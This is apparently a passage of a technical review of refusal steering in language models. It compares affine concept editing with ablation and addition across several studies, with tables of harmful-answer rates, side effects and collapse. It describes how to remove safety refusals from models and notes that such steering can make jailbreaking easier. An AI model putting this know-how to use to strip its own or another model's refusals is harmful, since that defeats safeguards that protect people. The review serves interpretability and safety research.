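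Over a range of settings, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts were closer with ACE than with addition, but they did not coincide at the settings where, by definition, they should. Marshall and colleagues call the method nearly perfectly standardized at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, a little outside the intended range of 0 to 1. ACE also improved on addition in the other models, though in some of them no method fully controlled refusal.

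Some of this advantage follows from the geometry. If refusal depended only on an activation's position along $r$, addition would produce two refusal curves of roughly the same shape, one unit apart, because it preserves the one-unit gap between harmful and harmless prompts. ACE removes that gap, so its curves would coincide. The distance that remains between ACE's curves is more informative, because it means that something other than position along $r$ at that layer still affects refusal.

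Marshall and colleagues suggest that the steering vectors may be flawed or that the projection may not erase everything. Even with equal averages, the later, nonlinear layers could still respond differently to the prompts. The vectors also come from the last token of the prompt, while the edit applies to every token, including those the model generates. The typical position along $r$ may be different at other tokens, so $\alpha = 0$ may no longer mean "like a harmless prompt" there.

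The evaluation has other gaps. A single judge model scored all the answers, and it came from the same family as the main model tested. It judged only whether the model had refused, so an incoherent answer could count as compliance. The paper shows refusal curves for the other models but reports no test of knowledge, reasoning or general text quality after the edit, though Arditi and colleagues ran several such tests for ablation. Without such tests for ACE, it is hard to know how its extra control affects a model's general performance.

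### What makes refusal "affine"

The "affine function" in the ACE paper's title is the coordinate $a(v)$, not the probability of refusal. A probability stays between 0 and 1, while a non-constant affine function of the activation eventually leaves that range. The probability may depend on $a(v)$ through an S-shaped curve, a sharp threshold or some other function.

Such a curve also cannot show that the coordinate is affine rather than linear. The linear coordinate $c(v)$ differs from $a(v)$ by a constant, so a model that starts to refuse at a certain value of one also starts to refuse at a certain value of the other. The distinction matters only when an edit sets the coordinate to zero, because the two coordinates are zero at different points. Addition shifts the coordinate rather than setting it to zero. The comparison between ACE and addition on Llama 3 therefore supports setting the component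 over shifting it, but evidence about where zero should be has to come from comparing ACE with ablation.

Marshall and colleagues found that ablation and ACE had very different effects on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent chat model. A recurrent model carries a running summary forward from one token to the next, whereas a transformer uses attention to draw on all the earlier tokens. With ablation, the model answered a harmful prompt with a jumble of digits, punctuation and word fragments, but with ACE at $\alpha = 0$ it answered the same prompt in coherent sentences and did not refuse. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that ablation was an "undesirably strong intervention" in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

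The affine account predicts this collapse for a model whose harmless average lies far from zero along $r$. But the collapse appears in only one model, and the paper illustrates it with a single prompt. That model also has a fundamentally different architecture from the transformers. The paper doesn't specify whether the ablation covered one layer, as ACE did, or every layer, as in Arditi's experiments. If it covered every layer, the number of edits could explain part of the damage.

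The most useful missing number is the constant $r \cdot r^- / \lVert r \rVert^2$ for Hermes Eagle and for the models that tolerated ablation. If it were large for Hermes Eagle and small for the others, that would link the collapse to the reference point. Sweeping $\alpha$ in ACE from 0 down to the value at which ACE becomes ablation would also support this link if the output changed from coherent text to nonsense along the way.

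## Tests by other groups

Since the ACE paper appeared, three studies have compared its edit with others on a wider range of models. Only one also measured how the refusal direction aligns with the harmless average, which determines whether zero is a sensible reference point.

### Linear and affine edits on six models

In *COSMIC*, Siu and colleagues describe a way to choose a refusal direction without reading the model's answers. For each candidate direction, they add refusal to harmless prompts, remove it from harmful ones, and measure how closely the edited activations resemble unedited activations from the other kind of prompt. They keep the candidate with the closest match. The procedure works with any edit that can add and remove refusal, so they ran it with a linear edit (ablation to remove refusal, addition to induce it) and with ACE ($\alpha = 0$ to remove it, $\alpha = 1$ to induce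 it).

The table gives their results for a deliberately difficult condition, in which a system prompt made the model refuse everything while they chose among the candidates. They computed the candidates from ordinary activations and ran the final tests without the system prompt. ACE scored the same in this condition as in the normal one. The first two columns of figures show the share of harmful prompts that led to an answer Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe, and the last two show the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

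| Model | Harmful answered, linear | Harmful answered, ACE | Harmless refused, linear | Harmless refused, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

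ACE removed refusal more fully than the linear edit in both Gemma models and the smaller Llama. The linear edit removed it more fully in the other three models, with the largest difference in Qwen2.5 72B.

These differences do not isolate the effect of the offset, the constant term that ACE adds to ablation. The linear edit also removes the direction at every layer, whereas ACE acts once, at the input of a single layer. The linear edit might do better because later layers can write the direction back after a single edit, though a single edit might also give ACE an advantage by disturbing the model less. A cleaner test would run ablation only at the layer where ACE acts.

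The two refusal-inducing columns are a fairer comparison because both edits there act at one layer. Addition moves harmless prompts one unit along $r$, which on average brings them to the position of the harmful average, where ACE also puts them at $\alpha = 1$. With the same direction, the two edits should have similar effects. They did in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but in Gemma 2 27B the linear edit induced almost no refusal and ACE induced a lot. A missing offset would not easily explain that gap. More likely, the selection step chose a different direction or layer for each edit. The older selection method, which uses the model's output, also failed to find a usable direction for the linear edit in this model. The largest gap in the table is therefore weak evidence about where zero should be. Siu and colleagues also write that they could not remove refusal from Gemma 2 27B with ACE,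 which is hard to reconcile with the 0.53.

They suspect that the trouble with this model lies in its activations, which have an unusually high cosine similarity between harmful and harmless prompts. That matters for the reference point too. The position of the harmless average along $r$ is

$$c(r^-) = \frac{\lVert r^- \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert} \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $r^-$ and $r$. If the two averages are very similar, $r$ is short compared with $r^-$, and a small cosine can produce a large constant. With $r^-$ twenty times as long as $r$, for instance, a cosine of 0.1 puts the harmless average at 2, twice as far from zero as it is from the harmful average. The low cosine similarities that Arditi's team plotted for harmless prompts are thus reassuring only if $r$ is not much shorter than a typical activation.

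Siu and colleagues also used ACE to restore refusal in five weakly aligned models. Three were chat models whose refusal they had first removed, and two were versions that other developers had fine-tuned to comply with everything. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 lowered the share of unsafe answers by 10 to 20% and had little effect on harmless prompts. Raising it to 2 or 3 did not steadily increase refusal in any of the models, and in Gemma 2 9B it produced more unsafe answers than no steering. They see this as evidence against both the linear and the affine view, because they think both predict a steady change, but they allow that the direction may be wrong.

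The result shows a limit on using ACE to control refusal, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that refusal depends on an affine coordinate, because refusal could rise and then fall as that coordinate increases. Settings of 2 and 3 also lie well beyond the average harmful prompt, and the derivation does not cover how the later layers will respond there.

### Side effects compared with four other methods

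Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, compared ACE with ablation, CAA, and two methods that compute their directions differently, PCA and LAT. They steered three models to answer harmful requests, hallucinate less (make fewer made-up or unsupported statements) or show less bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, "entanglement", is the root mean square change in score on the datasets outside the target. The ratios below are the gain on the target divided by entanglement. Higher is better, and a negative ratio means the target behaviour moved the wrong way.

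| Target | Edit | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal | ACE | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 |
| Removing refusal | Ablation | no value | 6.50 | 4.48 |
| Fewer hallucinations | ACE | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| Fewer hallucinations | Ablation | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Less bias | ACE | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| Less bias | Ablation | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |

For refusal, ACE had the best ratio in all three models, and none of the three methods missing from the table scored above 0.87. For bias, ablation beat ACE in every model, which suggests that measuring from the harmless average is not a general improvement. The comparison again used ablation at every layer but ACE at only one, so ACE's advantage on refusal may come from making fewer edits.

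Averaged over the methods, the largest side effects of removing refusal were on social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, and on moral and political judgements. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2%. Agreement with toxic statements and errors of moral judgement rose sharply in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen. Siu and colleagues normally rejected directions that greatly altered the model's predictions on everyday prompts. When they dropped this filter, side effects often more than doubled.

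Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that using difference-in-means steering to reduce unnecessary refusals left most refusals of harmful requests intact but made models easier to jailbreak. Even a broad set of tests can miss this kind of weakness if it doesn't include attacks. They did not test ACE.

### Ablation, offset and recentred direction at one layer

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, avoided the problem of unequal layers by making every edit in the same place, the residual stream after the last layer. Only a normalisation and a linear map separate this activation from the model's token scores, so they could derive what ablation does to the output. Let $h$ be the activation, $d$ the number of entries in it, $u$ the difference in means scaled to length 1, and $\ell(h)$ the list of token scores. After ablation, the scores become

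$$\ell(h') = \tau \left[\ell(h) - \sqrt{d}\,\kappa(h)\, f\right], \qquad \kappa(h) = \frac{h \cdot u}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

The list $f$ holds one fixed number for each token in the vocabulary, and $\tau$ is a positive factor that does not change which token ranks first. Ablation therefore always raises and lowers the scores of the same tokens, and the cosine $\kappa(h)$ sets the size of the change. Ablation leaves the scores unchanged only when this cosine is zero.

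On ordinary text, last-layer activations often cluster around a shared direction, far from the origin. Dang and Ngo define the overlap $\omega$ as the absolute value of the cosine between $u$ and the average direction of harmless activations. Since nearly all harmless activations point that way, the average push on harmless prompts is roughly proportional to $\omega$. The overlap is also approximately $|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle in the formula for $c(r^-)$, so a large overlap is a sign of a badly placed zero. The overlap was between 0.02 and 0.13 in four Qwen models and between 0.32 and 0.47 in two Llama and two Gemma models.

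In Llama 3.2 3B, $\kappa$ averaged −0.28 for harmless prompts and 0.32 for harmful ones. Zero is about halfway between these averages, so if the activations have similar lengths, ablation in this model is close to ACE at $\alpha = 0.5$. Under the affine account, some refusal should survive such an edit, as was observed.

Dang and Ngo tested two ways to correct the zero point. ACE's offset at $\alpha = 0$ keeps the direction and measures from the harmless average. Their own method recentres the direction by removing the part of $u$ along the shared direction, then ablates the remaining direction. Both leave the average harmless activation unchanged but treat variation around it differently.

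Suppose activations have two coordinates, the harmless average is $(10, 0)$, and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The shared direction is then the first coordinate, and the recentred direction is the second. A harmless activation at $(12, 0)$ is farther out than average along the shared direction but otherwise typical.

| Edit | $(10, 0)$ becomes | $(12, 0)$ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (6.4, −4.8) | (7.68, −5.76) |
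| Offset | (10, 0) | (11.28, −0.96) |
| Recentred direction | (10, 0) | (12, 0) |

The offset cancels the average displacement, but this correction still depends on how far out each activation lies. The recentred direction is unaffected by that variation but removes less of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. When the overlap is zero, the two corrections are the same.

Both corrections prevented collapse. Dang and Ngo counted an answer as collapsed if it was so repetitive that a compression program could shrink it to less than a fifth of its length. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation caused collapse on half of the test prompts, compared with 1% for either correction. Neither correction exceeded 3% in the other models. According to their formula, the model chooses the same few tokens at every step when the push is larger than the normal spread of the token scores. The ratio of push to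 spread was 1.03 for ablation in Gemma 2 9B and at most 0.90 in every other case. Although only one of the eight models collapsed, this is better evidence for the affine account than the ACE paper's single garbled answer from a recurrent model, because the edits differ only in how they correct for the origin.

The offset did much worse on harmless answers. Dang and Ngo compared the answers to 100 Alpaca prompts with and without the edit, and counted an answer as rewritten if the text similarity between the two versions fell below 0.5. These are the percentages of rewritten answers for the four models with a large overlap.

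| Model | Overlap $\omega$ | Ablation | Offset | Recentred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.32 | 87.5 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 45.8 | 72.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 44.2 | 71.7 | 25.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 32.8 |

In the last three models, the offset rewrote a share of answers 39 to 46 percentage points higher than the recentred direction did. In both Llama models, the offset also rewrote more answers than plain ablation, although in theory an edit measured from the harmless average should disturb harmless text less. In the Qwen models, where the overlap is small, the two corrections differed by at most 8 points.

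Dang and Ngo attribute the extra rewriting to variation along the shared direction, as in the example above. They measured the offset at the last token of the prompt but applied it to every generated token, as ACE does, and this mismatch may also contribute.

A judge model that compared edited answers with the originals usually had no strong preference. The clear exception was the offset in Gemma 2 9B, where the judge rated 28% of the answers worse and 4.5% better. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, moving by at most 0.7 points for any edit in any model. *COSMIC* reports no significant differences between methods on three reasoning and truthfulness tests, but those tests are also multiple-choice and could miss large changes in free text.

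The derivation holds only at the last layer, and Dang and Ngo stress that they tested ACE's offset there, "not ACE at its authors' mid-network layer". An edit in the middle of a model passes through many more layers, which might absorb or amplify the disturbance. Their figures show that a correct average is not enough to protect harmless text, but no one has measured how large the problem is for ACE as published.

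They also found a fault in how such experiments are scored. On the same collapsed answers from Gemma 2 9B, Llama Guard 3 judged 98.3% harmful, while a different safety classifier judged 1.7% harmful. This might explain the puzzling *COSMIC* result for that model, in which raising $\alpha$ to 2 or 3 increased unsafe answers and reduced refusals of harmless prompts. If strong steering had made the text collapse, Llama Guard 3 could have judged the collapsed answers unsafe, and their lack of stock refusal phrases could have lowered the refusal count.

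### Whether one direction is enough

An offset corrects an activation's position only along $r$, so it does not affect refusal that lies in other directions. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tried to count how many directions are needed to control refusal. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensional if control improves as they use more directions, up to $t$, and then levels off. This must hold both when they add the directions to induce the behaviour and when they ablate them to suppress it. They count an answer as a success only if it is also coherent.

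For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. This supports ACE's use of a single direction. But several different directions worked about equally well, and each has its own harmless position, so the offset depends on the choice of $r$ and is not a property of refusal itself.

The result was different when an instruction told the model to refuse every request, even harmless ones. Even five directions did not reliably control this refusal. Ablation had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Part of the difference may come from the set-up. Wang and colleagues computed the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts, but they computed the general refusal directions from refusals and helpful answers to the same prompt. The instruction to refuse also stays in the context, where later layers can attend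 to it again after an edit.

Their ablation sets the components along all the chosen directions to zero, so it has the same weakness as ablation along one. The affine version would be

$$v' = v - Pv + Pr^-,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the directions span. It might prevent some of the incoherence in Qwen, if a badly placed zero is the cause. It would not help in Llama if the relevant directions are missing from the set.

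Joad and colleagues derived directions from 11 sets of prompts and found that adding any of them raised refusal. The style of refusal varied with the direction. A direction from prompts that treat the model as human made it stress that it is not, while one from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a small core of features common to all the sets and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few. Adding any direction probably activates the shared core, which would partly explain why one direction can look sufficient. Inducing refusal with a direction therefore doesn't show that the same direction can be used to remove every kind of refusal.

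The geometry gives a rough estimate of how much ACE would leave behind. Suppose two kinds of refusal share a harmless average and their directions have cosine similarity $s$. Applying ACE at $\alpha = 0$ along the first direction leaves a fraction $1 - s^2$ of the second kind's displacement along its own direction. At the typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, that is 84% to 64%. This fraction does not depend on the offset, so it is the same for ablation. Joad and colleagues found that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal more broadly than most of the directions from individual sets, which suggests that the choice of prompts for the averages can matter more than the choice between a linear and an affine edit.

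A single average may not fully capture unnecessary refusals, which are the refusals developers would most like to correct. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that it takes substantially more principal components (independent axes of variation) to account for 80% of the variance in activations for wrongly refused harmless prompts than for refused harmful ones. The variance also reflects differences in topic and wording, so the number of components is not a count of refusal directions.

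*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablating one direction separates refusal from general abilities less cleanly in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, than in ordinary chat models. An offset could reduce the damage to those abilities if it comes from setting the component along the direction to zero when zero is not a natural value for it. But the model may also use the direction for other tasks. In that case, fixing the component at any single value would erase information those tasks need, whether by ACE or by ablation.
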